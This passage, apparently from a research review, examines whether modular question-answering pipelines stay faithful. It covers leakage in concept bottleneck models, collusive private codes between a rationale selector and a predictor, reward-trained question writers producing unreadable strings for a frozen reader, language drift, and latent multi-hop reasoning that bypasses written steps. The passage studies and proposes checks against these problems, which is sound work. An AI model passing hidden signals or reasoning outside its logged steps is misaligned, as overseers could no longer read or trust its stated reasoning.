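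The text task was DROP, the dataset of arithmetic and comparison questions on which Khot and colleagues tested ModularQA. Here each module spreads its attention over the words of a paragraph. Annotators marked the correct phrases for 215 questions, and the error of a module is:

error = −(sum over the correct phrases of log(attention on that phrase))

A lower error is better. If there is only one correct phrase, the error is close to 0 when that phrase gets nearly all the attention and 4.6 (with natural logarithms) when it gets 1%. If there are several, they split the attention and their errors add up, so the figures are useful only for comparing networks on the same questions.

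Both measures rely on human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as a test of faithfulness. Their objection is weaker here because later modules compute with the same outputs that are compared with the labels. If Count receives only Find's probabilities, wrong boxes affect the answer as well as the display.

The measure is meant to catch failures that the final answer does not reveal. In one example, the network correctly judged "All the dogs are black" to be false, although Find had missed one of the dogs. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Find had performed Filter's step as well as its own.

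### Three ways to count

Subramanian and colleagues built the image network with three different versions of Count:

- Layer-count receives the probabilities and the visual features of the boxes, and passes them through trainable layers. It is flexible enough to do some of the finding and filtering itself.
- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no trainable parameters. It would count twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object.
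- Graph-count doesn't receive the visual features either. It has fewer than 300 parameters, with which it learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes.

With Layer-count, the network's accuracy was 71.2%, close to the 71.7% reached by a network without modules, but its faithfulness was only 0.11. In one example, Find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but Count still returned the correct number. Faithfulness rose to 0.28 with either of the other versions.

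Sum-count can't adapt to the modules before it, so it resembles a frozen reader, whereas Graph-count trains with the rest of the network. Their equal scores suggest that the improvement came from withholding the visual features, not from preventing Count from learning. Freezing may therefore add little when the interface is already narrow. This is weak evidence, though, because Graph-count is so small that it could hardly have learned an elaborate shortcut.

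Two other remedies concern the earlier modules. In the pretrained network that Subramanian and colleagues built on, the representation of each word also reflects the words around it. Given a sentence about llamas eating, Find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. One remedy, "decontextualizing" the input, is to blank out the words that a step is not about. The other is to pretrain Find and Filter on a separate dataset that has labels for their outputs.

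The table lists these remedies, and two from the text network, alongside the safeguards of the follow-up pipeline. Each row changes one thing, except that Layer-count and Sum-count differ both in their inputs and in whether they can learn.

| Change | Nearest safeguard | Faithfulness | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: Layer-count to Sum-count | Freezing and a narrower interface | 0.11 to 0.28 | 71.2 to 68.4 |
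| Images: Layer-count to Graph-count | Narrower interface | 0.11 to 0.28 | 71.2 to 69.6 |
| Images: decontextualize, with Graph-count | Narrower interface | 0.28 to 0.33 | 69.6 to 67.3 |
| Images: pretrain Find and Filter, with Graph-count | Single-hop training | 0.28 to 0.36 | 69.6 to 69.6 |
| Text: remove the module that answers directly | Narrower interface | error 9.5 to 6.9 | 63.5 to 60.8 |
| Text: supervise intermediate outputs | Single-hop training | error 11.2 to 6.5 | 65.3 to 65.7 |

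In these experiments, training modules on their own steps did not lower scores, while narrowing their input lowered them by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The comparison with single-hop training is loose because the extra training here went to the earlier modules, not the one that gives the answer.

With Graph-count, pretraining and decontextualized inputs combined, the image network reached 68.7% accuracy and a faithfulness of 0.47. Its faithfulness was four times that of the Layer-count network, and its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Faithfulness was still only about half the ceiling of 0.89, partly because the network failed to recognize some objects. The find module averaged 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 on safety pins. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over every use of a module instead of over examples, the gain in faithfulness was smaller, from 0.39 for the Layer-count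 network to 0.55 for the combined one.

### Removing a direct route to the answer

The text network could include a module, Extract-answer, that takes the answer straight from the paragraph. It handles questions that the other modules can't express, but whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training on that question, and the shared language model learns to do the reasoning internally. Removing Extract-answer lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9, but also lowered F1 by 2.7 points.

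Subramanian and colleagues also trained networks on 4,000 questions with program labels. The networks learned which steps to take, but this did not make the modules carry them out, and the error was 11.2, the highest of any version. Supervising intermediate outputs reduced the error to 6.5. This supervision came from rules instead of annotators and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates. The error of the Find module, which had no such labels, also fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

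Leaving out a needed module can also do harm. Without a module that picks the largest number, the program for "longest touchdown" is reduced to Find[touchdown], and Find has to select the longest touchdown itself. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the sorting and comparison modules, the error was 8.4. They call this a deterioration, which makes sense only relative to the supervised network's 6.5.

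More faithful modules did not always generalize better. In one text experiment, models trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. In three similar tests on images, however, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. A designer who selects networks by accuracy might therefore choose the least faithful one.

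### Training the final module on true or predicted concepts

Concept bottleneck models offer a closer parallel to the missing experiment, because researchers have compared ways of training the final module. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. One network, g, takes an x-ray x and predicts ten clinical concepts c, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. A second network, f, takes only these predictions and gives the grade y. They compared three ways to train the two networks:

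- Independent: g learns to predict c from x, and f learns to predict y from the true c.
- Sequential: g learns first and then stays fixed, and f learns to predict y from g(x).
- Joint: both learn together to minimize (error in y) + λ × (error in c), where λ sets the weight of the concepts.

Malon and Bai's reader resembles the independent f because it learned from questions people wrote but has to answer generated ones. Continuing to train it on the generated follow-ups would be like sequential training, and also updating the generator to improve the final answer would be like joint training.

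On the x-rays, sequential and joint training both had an error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.435 of independent training. On a second task, identifying 200 species of birds from attributes such as wing color, the error rates were 24.0% for independent, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports little difference between independent and sequential training on the birds, with accuracies of 70.38% and 69.87%. Letting the final module adapt to predicted concepts, as sequential training does, helped a little on the x-rays but not on the birds.

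When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted x-ray concepts with the true ones, the independent model became the most accurate. But in a joint model with a small λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The final network had apparently learned to use information in the predicted concepts other than their stated meaning, which researchers call leakage.

### Where leakage remained

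Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept network to predict whether a handwritten digit is a four and whether it is a five, using images that included neither. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concept questions was always no, so the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

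The concept network outputs a probability instead of a yes or no, and that probability reflects how closely an image resembles a four or a five. The second network learned to extract information about the digit from these differences. It could not have learned this from the true concept labels, which were identical for every image. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the final task can't influence the concepts, but the 69% result shows that this is not enough to prevent leakage if the second network can adapt to what it receives.

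Joint training adds pressure to hide extra information in the concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues used a synthetic task whose answer depended on three concepts, but gave the model only two. A network trained on the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The joint model scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third.

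Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage of a concept about the task as:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. Leakage is positive if the predicted concept is more informative about the answer than the true concept. In models whose two parts were trained independently and which rounded each concept to 0 or 1, leakage did not differ significantly from zero. In jointly trained models that passed on probabilities, leakage never fell to zero, no matter how much weight the concepts were given.

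Accurate predictions of the concepts and the answer do not show how well a model will perform when given the true concepts. On a dataset of colored shapes, two joint models predicted the concepts and the answer almost perfectly. When their predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model was still as accurate as a network trained on true concepts, but the other was 67 points less accurate than that network.

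Rounding alone may not prevent leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage still occurs when concepts are only 0 or 1. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information. In the models where Parisini and colleagues found no leakage, the final network had also learned only from true concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses independent training as its minimal-leakage baseline for this reason.

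Some newer designs may avoid the problem in other ways. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so accuracy above chance would suggest leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A similar test could shuffle follow-up questions among examples and retrain the reader. If the reader still answered some examples correctly, it would not have needed the proper follow-up for those.

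There is also evidence against limiting the final module too much. Parisini and colleagues trained joint models whose final network could only add up weighted concepts, on tasks where concepts interact in more complicated ways. Leakage rose in seven of nine cases because the concept network encoded the missing interactions in its outputs. Sum-count, by contrast, made the image network more faithful. The results probably differ because Sum-count could still do most of its job and the weighted sum could not. A reader that can't return "yes" or "no" could create the same problem if the question writer were trained for correct answers, because the writer would have to make up for what the reader can't do.

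### Codes made of ordinary words

Hidden information can pass through words as well as through numerical concepts. In rationale extraction, a selector network picks a few words from a text, and a predictor network classifies the text from those words alone. This restriction guarantees that the selected words were responsible for the classification, as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) notes, but perhaps not because of what they mean.

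Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can learn to classify every review correctly from the position of the word, even if the word is "the". This is a form of collusion, in which joint training produces a private code between the two networks.

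In a test on beer reviews, selectors picked 10% of the words. With a standard selector, accuracy was 82.05%, and people had marked 86.14% of the selected words as relevant. When the selector also received a prediction of the label, it could signal the label through its choice of words instead of finding evidence for it. Accuracy rose to 87.10%, close to the 87.59% possible with the full text, but only 68.37% of the selected words were relevant.

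To fix this, they added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. Training rewards the selector when this network fails, so the selector has to pick the informative words. Accuracy stayed high, at 86.16%, and the share of relevant words rose back to 85.67%.

The problem persists. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that the selector can create a false link between words and labels even in clean data where the two are unrelated. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which such systems selected poor rationales when built on pretrained language models.

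Training the selector and predictor separately prevents them from developing a shared code. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes an earlier method that takes the selected words from an already trained model and trains the selector and predictor independently. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) trains a selector for pathology images on top of a frozen classifier. The classifier can't learn a new code, but the selector could still learn to exploit the classifier's existing responses.

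### How far this carries over to modules that exchange text

The leak in the digit experiment depended on small differences between probabilities, which a follow-up question doesn't contain, but the question's wording can carry other signals. A generator that could choose between two acceptable wordings at ten points in a question could send 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages without changing the question's meaning. The beer reviews are therefore the most relevant warning, since the predictor there received only real words.

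A code also needs a sender whose training rewards it and a receiver that can learn it. Malon and Bai's pipeline has neither, because the generator is trained to imitate questions and the reader is frozen. Unfreezing only the reader would supply a receiver, as in sequential training. The reader would probably learn to use any extra clues in the follow-up questions, such as leftover words from the original question. Judging by the x-ray and bird results, accuracy might improve little or not at all. Also training the generator for the final answer would be riskier, because that training could reward a code.

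The image results are the hardest to apply, since a low faithfulness score can result from a module failing to recognize an object, such as a safety pin. The DROP experiments are easier to apply because their modules work on paragraphs and use BERT, as many reader models do. But these modules exchange attention weights instead of sentences, and weights are harder for a person to read than a written question.

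The final network in an independently trained concept model is small and has learned only from true concepts, so it has had no chance to learn what other information predicted concepts might carry. A general-purpose language model is larger and has learned far more before it is frozen, so freezing it gives much less protection than results from these small networks suggest.

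## Experiments that train the question writer against a frozen reader

A frozen reader can't learn its half of a private code, unlike the predictor in the experiments with beer reviews. But if training rewards the question writer whenever the frozen reader answers correctly, the writer can learn to produce strings that work well on that reader but that a person may not understand. Malon and Bai's generator only learned to imitate questions, so its training didn't favor such strings. Researchers at Google tried the reward-based approach in 2017, and some recent search agents use versions of it.

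### How the reward loop works

The reader's loss can't send a gradient back through written words. Reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward, gets around this because it needs only the reader's answers. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, trained a question writer with this loop:

1. The writer receives an original question and samples several rewritten versions. Prob(q) is the probability it gives to version q.
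2. The frozen reader answers each version.
3. A program compares each answer with the reference answer to the original question. The F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is the reward R.
4. The program estimates B, the average reward for that original question, and updates the writer:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × (R − B) × gradient of log Prob(q)

Versions that earn more than the average become more probable, and the others become less probable.

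Suppose Malon and Bai's generator learned this way and sampled three follow-ups to the Cunningham question. "Where is bishop gorman high school located?" leads the reader to answer "Summerlin, Nevada", which has an F1 of 0.67. "When did bishop gorman open?" leads to a date, which scores 0. The third, "name city gorman gorman city", happens to make the reader return only "Summerlin", which scores 1. The average is 0.56, so training pushes the generator toward the garbled string with a weight of 0.44 and toward the proper question with a weight of only 0.11.

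The formula has no term for whether a person can understand q. Feng and colleagues had to search deliberately for strings like "did" that work for a reader model but not for a person, but the reward loop can produce them as a side effect of training.

### Rewriting Jeopardy! clues

Buck and colleagues called their system Active Question Answering. They tested it on SearchQA, a dataset of more than 140,000 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each with snippets from Google search results. The reader was BiDAF, a neural network that picks a phrase from a text. They trained it on the clues and then froze it. The writer began as a translation network trained to paraphrase English, first on United Nations documents in six languages and then on about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions. They then trained it with rewards for 100,000 steps.

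Buck and colleagues note that they could have trained the writer and reader together. They froze the reader because they wanted the writer to communicate with a system it had no control over, not to make reasoning visible. Their writer also receives no premise that it could copy into the question. The experiment is still a good test of how reward changes the writer's wording.

The full system sends BiDAF twenty versions of a clue, and another trained network selects one of the answers. The table gives F1 on the test questions:

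| Text sent to BiDAF | One version | Twenty versions and a selector |
|---|---|---|
| The clue itself | 34.6 | n/a |
| Rewrites before reward training | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Rewrites after reward training | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Reward training raised the score of a single rewrite by 5.8 points, enough to exceed the score of the original clue. But most of the full system's gain came from using twenty rewrites and a selector, which scored 8.3 points more than the clue even before reward training. Reward training added another 2.7 points.

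The companion paper, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, examines the wording. SearchQA strips small words from the clues, so the writer receives text like "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". These are some of its rewrites:

| What the clue asks for | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| The count who wrote "War and Peace" and influenced Gandhi | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |
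| The state where the Cleveland Peninsula is | The cleveland peninsula 40 miles? | What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state? |
| The nation also known as Nippon | Aka nippon written form artistic expression? | What is name did people nation aka nippon wrote brush expression? |

On the last clue, BiDAF answered "julian" before reward training and "japan" after it.

After reward training, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", up from only nine of about 12,000 before. Buck and colleagues suspect that the phrase helps because nearly every answer is some kind of name. The average rewrite also grew from 6.3 to 11.9 words and repeated more words. A separate language model rated the new rewrites as less probable English than the earlier ones or the stripped clues. The clues can't have caused the odd style, since the writer had produced more fluent questions from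 the same ones before reward training.

The rewrites do follow a logic. Repeating "state" gives weight to an important word, and changing "influenced" to "influence" may help it match the text. Search engines have long used both techniques. As with a keyword search, a person can usually recognize the topic of a rewrite but would often struggle to say what it asks. Some changes, such as turning "dense" into the nonsense word "densey", could help only because BiDAF also processes the letters within words.

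The earlier, more fluent rewrites were not always better explanations. "Who influenced count wrote war?" omits Gandhi and reverses the direction of the influence.

Training could also fail in simpler ways. Sometimes the writer settled on one meaningless string for every clue, which still earned a fair reward because BiDAF can find a plausible answer without using the question. Buck and colleagues usually prevented this with a bonus for variety. The writer could also copy the clue almost unchanged, which earned only what BiDAF could score alone.

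Other work on question writing found a similar gap between rewards and people's judgments. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained a question writer to earn higher rewards, but the rewards agreed poorly with human ratings, and the writer had learned to exploit weaknesses in the rewards. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) used a reader to score whether generated questions could be answered, and these scores also correlated poorly with people's judgments. The paper attributes this to the reader's limited ability and predicts that the reward will improve as readers do.

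### Search agents with frozen and trained readers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a search agent while freezing the language model that gives the answer. The agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, starts by searching with the original question. It selects up to three useful documents, decides whether to continue, and writes another query if needed. The frozen reader then receives the original question and all the selected documents. The reward is the gain over a single plain search:

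reward = accuracy with the agent's documents − accuracy with the top three documents for the original question

Jiang and colleagues kept only training questions for which the second term was 0, so the agent's reward was 1 when the reader was right and 0 when it was wrong. The questions came from HotpotQA and the single-hop dataset Natural Questions. Training used about 2,400 examples and took 114 minutes. They estimate that Search-R1, an agent that also learns to answer, would take 3,780 minutes on the same hardware.

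They freeze the reader for practical reasons. Doing so reduces the compute needed for training, separates the effect of better searching from that of better answering, and lets the agent work with proprietary models that outsiders can't retrain. The design does not make the reasoning visible, because the reader is a general-purpose model that receives the original question and all the evidence.

For example, in one of their logs the agent has to find the year of a film about the inventor of a solar house built with earth-packed tires. The first search identifies the house as an Earthship and the inventor as Michael Reynolds. The agent then writes "What year was the film made about the inventor of Earthship?" and finds *Garbage Warrior*, a 2007 film about Reynolds. This query is an ordinary question that includes the result of the first step, but it goes only to the search engine. The reader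 answers the original question from five documents, and the log doesn't show how it connects them.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to reason, search and answer. The model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so nothing directly rewards clear queries or sound written reasoning. The training questions, about 170,000, again came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 reached an average EM of 43.1 over seven datasets, including 43.3 on HotpotQA and 19.6 on MuSiQue. An untrained model with one plain search averaged 30.4, and a model that learned from the same reward without searching averaged 27.6.

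Search-R1's queries are easy to read in the logs that Jin and colleagues print. To find where the singer behind the fragrance "Curious" was born, the model searches for "Curious fragrance information", finds Britney Spears, searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", and finds McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for the location of McComb, although it already has the answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this last search as self-verification, but the model's written reason is that it still needs to find which city and state McComb is in.

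These queries are far more readable than the *Jeopardy!* rewrites, even though Search-R1 trained its reader and Active Question Answering kept its reader frozen. The comparison is loose, because Search-R1 started from a much stronger language model and wrote its queries for a search engine. Still, it suggests that freezing the reader is not the only thing that affects how readable the questions are. Readable queries also don't guarantee a faithful log, because Search-R1 has the original question and every retrieved passage when it answers.

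Jiang and colleagues also gave a frozen Qwen2.5-7B the documents that Search-R1 had found, which allows a rough comparison of a trained and a frozen reader on the same evidence. In the table, "accuracy" counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer or a judging model accepts it. The averages cover six datasets.

| Source of the documents | Reader | Average accuracy | Average EM | Accuracy on MuSiQue |
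|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Search-R1 | 52.7 | 43.6 | 28.5 |
| Search-R1 | Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 17.3 | 27.6 |
| s3 | Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 17.7 | 23.9 |

The frozen reader had slightly higher accuracy than the trained one but a far lower EM score, presumably because Search-R1 had learned to give short answers in the expected form. EM is a poor measure here, since in a check of 1,000 answers, only 15.8% of those that people had judged correct also counted as correct by EM. Much of the apparent benefit of training a reader can therefore come from the format of its answers.

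### The case for training the reader too

A question writer may plan steps that a frozen reader carries out badly. In *JADE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the modules should adapt to each other. In their system, one Qwen2.5-7B model fills every role except the search engine. A planner chooses which modules to run, and the others split questions, select documents and write answers. The researchers train all the roles together with a shared reward for the final answer, minus a penalty for long searches.

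JADE averaged 58.24 F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, compared with 41.13 when every role but the planner was frozen. This is the closest available comparison of frozen and co-trained readers. With OpenAI's larger GPT-4o in the frozen roles, the average was 56.82, but on HotpotQA alone that system scored slightly higher than JADE, with 58.14 against 57.02.

The 17-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of unfreezing the reader, because the roles that write sub-questions and select documents had also been frozen. F1 also penalizes extra words, so some of the gain may again come from the format of the answers. It is also unclear which planner the frozen system used, because Chen and colleagues report 41.13 both as the result with the jointly trained planner and as the result before joint training.

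Other results also favor co-training. Adding a document selector to JADE lowered F1 from 41.74 to 41.13 when the modules were frozen, but raised it from 57.10 to 58.24 after joint training. *CoSearch* (2026) trains a search agent together with a module that ranks documents. Its F1 was 6.6% higher than Search-R1's with a 7-billion-parameter agent and 10.0% higher with a smaller one. The ranker outputs a list of passages that a person can read, so a designer could train a question writer and a ranker together and still keep a single-hop reader frozen.

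If the reader is trained too, it may start doing work that the visible steps don't show. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer generator together. Training all three worked best, and leaving the selector out of the training did the least harm because, according to the paper, the answer generator had learned to cope with irrelevant documents itself. That helps accuracy, and users who mainly need correct answers may prefer it, but Malon and Bai froze their reader to prevent it from taking over other components' work in this hidden way.

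### Keeping the questions readable

One remedy is to have the writer imitate human questions. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason why this helps. They study language models that write out reasoning before an answer, and define a model's language drift as:

drift = average over prompts x of KL(human text given x ‖ model's text given x)

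The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when they are identical and grows without limit as the probability the model gives to what people write approaches 0. Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, because the written steps can change in any way that leaves the answers right. Imitation does set a limit, because its target is a fixed set of texts, but that limit may be loose and the texts may be bad questions.

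Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, though they have not yet tested this in experiments. Their measure of drift includes the final answer, so a model that becomes certain of the right answer drifts away from people, who are sometimes wrong, even if its steps stay in plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable steps must reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that if a model wrote human-like steps before correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, the steps would no longer mean what they mean when people write them. That concern hardly applies to a question about where a school is.

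Limiting drift can even improve performance. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy to succeed at a task, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift and raised the success rate in both a toy communication game and a translation game.

A second remedy is a penalty for moving away from natural language. The usual form compares the model with its own starting point:

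objective = reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Search-R1 and s3 both use this penalty with β = 0.001, although Jin and colleagues say it is meant to stabilize training. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) tested its effect on language, starting from a model that writes image captions. Training with reward distorted the structure of the captions more than any other method did, and the penalty limited changes in both structure and meaning.

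Rewarding fluency alone is less effective. In a translation game, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) gave models a bonus for text that a language model found probable. The bonus reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning, and the models overused common function words. A follow-up question could also be fluent but name the wrong school, so a penalty should come with a check on content. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, a reward for relevance matched human ratings most closely and led to the best questions.

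Designers can also stop training the writer after imitation and choose among many of its questions. This approach resisted drift well in the caption experiments. In the *Jeopardy!* experiments, a writer trained only by imitation scored 42.9 F1 with twenty rewrites and a selector, just 2.7 points below the one trained with reward.

A third remedy is to test the questions on a reader that wasn't used in training. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test for documents. They trained s3, a search agent, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader. Its gain over plain search was 7.0 points with that reader, 7.6 with a smaller Qwen model and 7.8 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. If the agent had learned to exploit quirks of its training reader, the gain should have been largest with that reader, but it was the smallest of the three. The test doesn't cover the wording of the agent's queries,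 though, because none of the readers received the queries.

To test wording, Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models on school math problems, either by imitation or by reward. Other models then received part of the written reasoning, without the problem, and guessed the writer's answer. Reasoning from the reward-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow than reasoning from the imitation-trained ones, even at similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training.

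This suggests that reward changes a model's language mainly when the model has to learn something new, which may be one reason Search-R1's queries stayed readable. Llama and Gemma models given the same reward training with different random seeds also had trouble following each other's reasoning. The language had apparently changed differently in each run, so an outside reader has a good chance of exposing a private code.

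In a follow-up pipeline, the second reader should have a different design and training data. A word like "densey" would probably confuse a reader that doesn't process letters. But two readers can share a shortcut, so a stricter test would be to have people answer the follow-up question, without seeing the original question, from several paragraphs about different schools.

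## Tests of whether language models connect facts without writing them down

Many recent systems, including the search agent s3, use a frozen general-purpose language model as their reader. Training doesn't make such a model a single-hop reader, because the text it learns from contains all kinds of reasoning. The model might still act like one if it couldn't combine facts without writing down the intermediate result. A designer could then tell it to answer immediately, and any combining would have to happen in earlier steps that are logged.

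To test whether language models can connect facts internally, researchers ask multi-hop questions and allow no written reasoning before the answer. If a model answers correctly without guessing or having memorized the answer, it has connected the facts inside the network, which is called latent multi-hop reasoning.

A model given the Cunningham question without any passages has to recall his school and its location from its parameters. If it is instead given the pasted question and the school's paragraph, it has both facts in its prompt and only needs to connect them. The reader in a pipeline has the facts in its prompt, but most of the research is about models that have to recall them.

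### Joining facts from memory

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained language models on invented facts, so the models couldn't have seen the answers before. Each example links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

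There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question, both with the steps written out and with an immediate answer, so that the models could learn to join facts of this kind. For the other 243, the data contained only the two single-hop questions, always in separate examples. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about these 243 pairs.

Balesni and colleagues trained four models, ranging from Meta's Llama 3 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions if they wrote out the spouse's name first. Without that step, they did no better than chance. In the two models that allowed a closer check, the correct city was about as improbable as a city shuffled in from another question, so training had not made the right answer even slightly more likely.

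One possible cause is that the model stores the facts in the wrong layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. To answer the question about Russ, the model has to recall Hay in one layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. It can't do this if only an earlier layer holds the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore taught Llama 3 8B the marriages by updating only its early layers and the birthplaces by updating only its middle layers. This didn't help. They also added a loss that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally, but the model learned to do so only for the training questions.

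However, the models could sometimes join facts under other conditions. In another experiment, only the first fact was invented, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had already learned about Scala from ordinary text, and the two-hop questions asked who created Nadia's favorite language or when it first came out. Across 63 types of question, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, which is well above chance but a little under a third of what it would have scored by always combining the facts it recalled.

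### Ruling out memorized answers

When both facts are natural, the question's subject and its answer may have appeared together in the model's training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, so a model could answer without finding the year. It could also name a country that often comes up.

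Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to prevent this:

1. They kept a question only if its subject and its answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections.
2. They asked each question again with the subject or the first step left out. If a model was right both times, they did not count that question for it.
3. They excluded responses in which the model wrote out the intermediate answer or listed several candidates.
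4. They counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts.

On the remaining questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 8.4% of the time when answering immediately, and GPT-4o 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it was right 92.8% of the time. Without the precautions, the average score for immediate answers was about three times as high, so many correct answers in earlier tests were probably memorized or guessed rather than reasoned out.

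The scores behind these low averages vary widely with the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% when the bridge entity was a country but 6.7% when it was a year, and GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 5.7%. About 96% of the dataset's 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the averages mostly reflect those. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. The bridge entity in the Cunningham question is a school. The closest type in SOCRATES is a university, but only 58 questions have one, too few for a reliable score.

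Newer models generally do better at connecting facts without writing them down. One set of test questions links real-world facts through numbers, such as asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. However, Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two-hop questions, more than its successor, Opus 4.5. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

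The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include a boost from filler, which is meaningless text between the question and the answer, here the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks note in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. On two-hop questions, it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%.

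Users can't switch off written reasoning in this Gemini model, so the test supplied the beginning of its reply and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The scores are too high if some responses left out the reasoning that had produced them. The unusual setup may also have lowered the scores.

### Joining facts in the prompt

Tests of memory can underestimate a reader, because a reader is given its facts and doesn't have to recall them. Balesni and colleagues showed this by putting their invented facts in the prompt instead of training Llama 3 8B on them. The prompt listed the marriages and birthplaces of eleven couples in random order, and the model had to immediately name the birthplace of a given person's spouse. This time, it got some of the two-hop questions right. It also succeeded when both facts had been in the same training document, but in that case it may simply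 have learned to associate the person with the spouse's birthplace.

For a frozen reader, the result with facts in the prompt matters most, because the pasted question and the school's paragraph also supply both facts there. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this case is easier because the network can attend to both facts at once instead of looking them up in its parameters. The same model that joined facts in the prompt stayed at chance on facts it had learned separately. Failure on a memory test is therefore not evidence that a model will act as a single-hop reader.

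Some large models can join facts in the prompt almost perfectly when the task is simple. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel laureates by year, and a question that required chaining the tables. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered, without writing any steps, all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The task requires only finding an entry in one table and matching it with an identical entry in the next. The pasted question requires little more, since the name "Bishop Gorman High School" appears in both the pasted premise and the school's paragraph.

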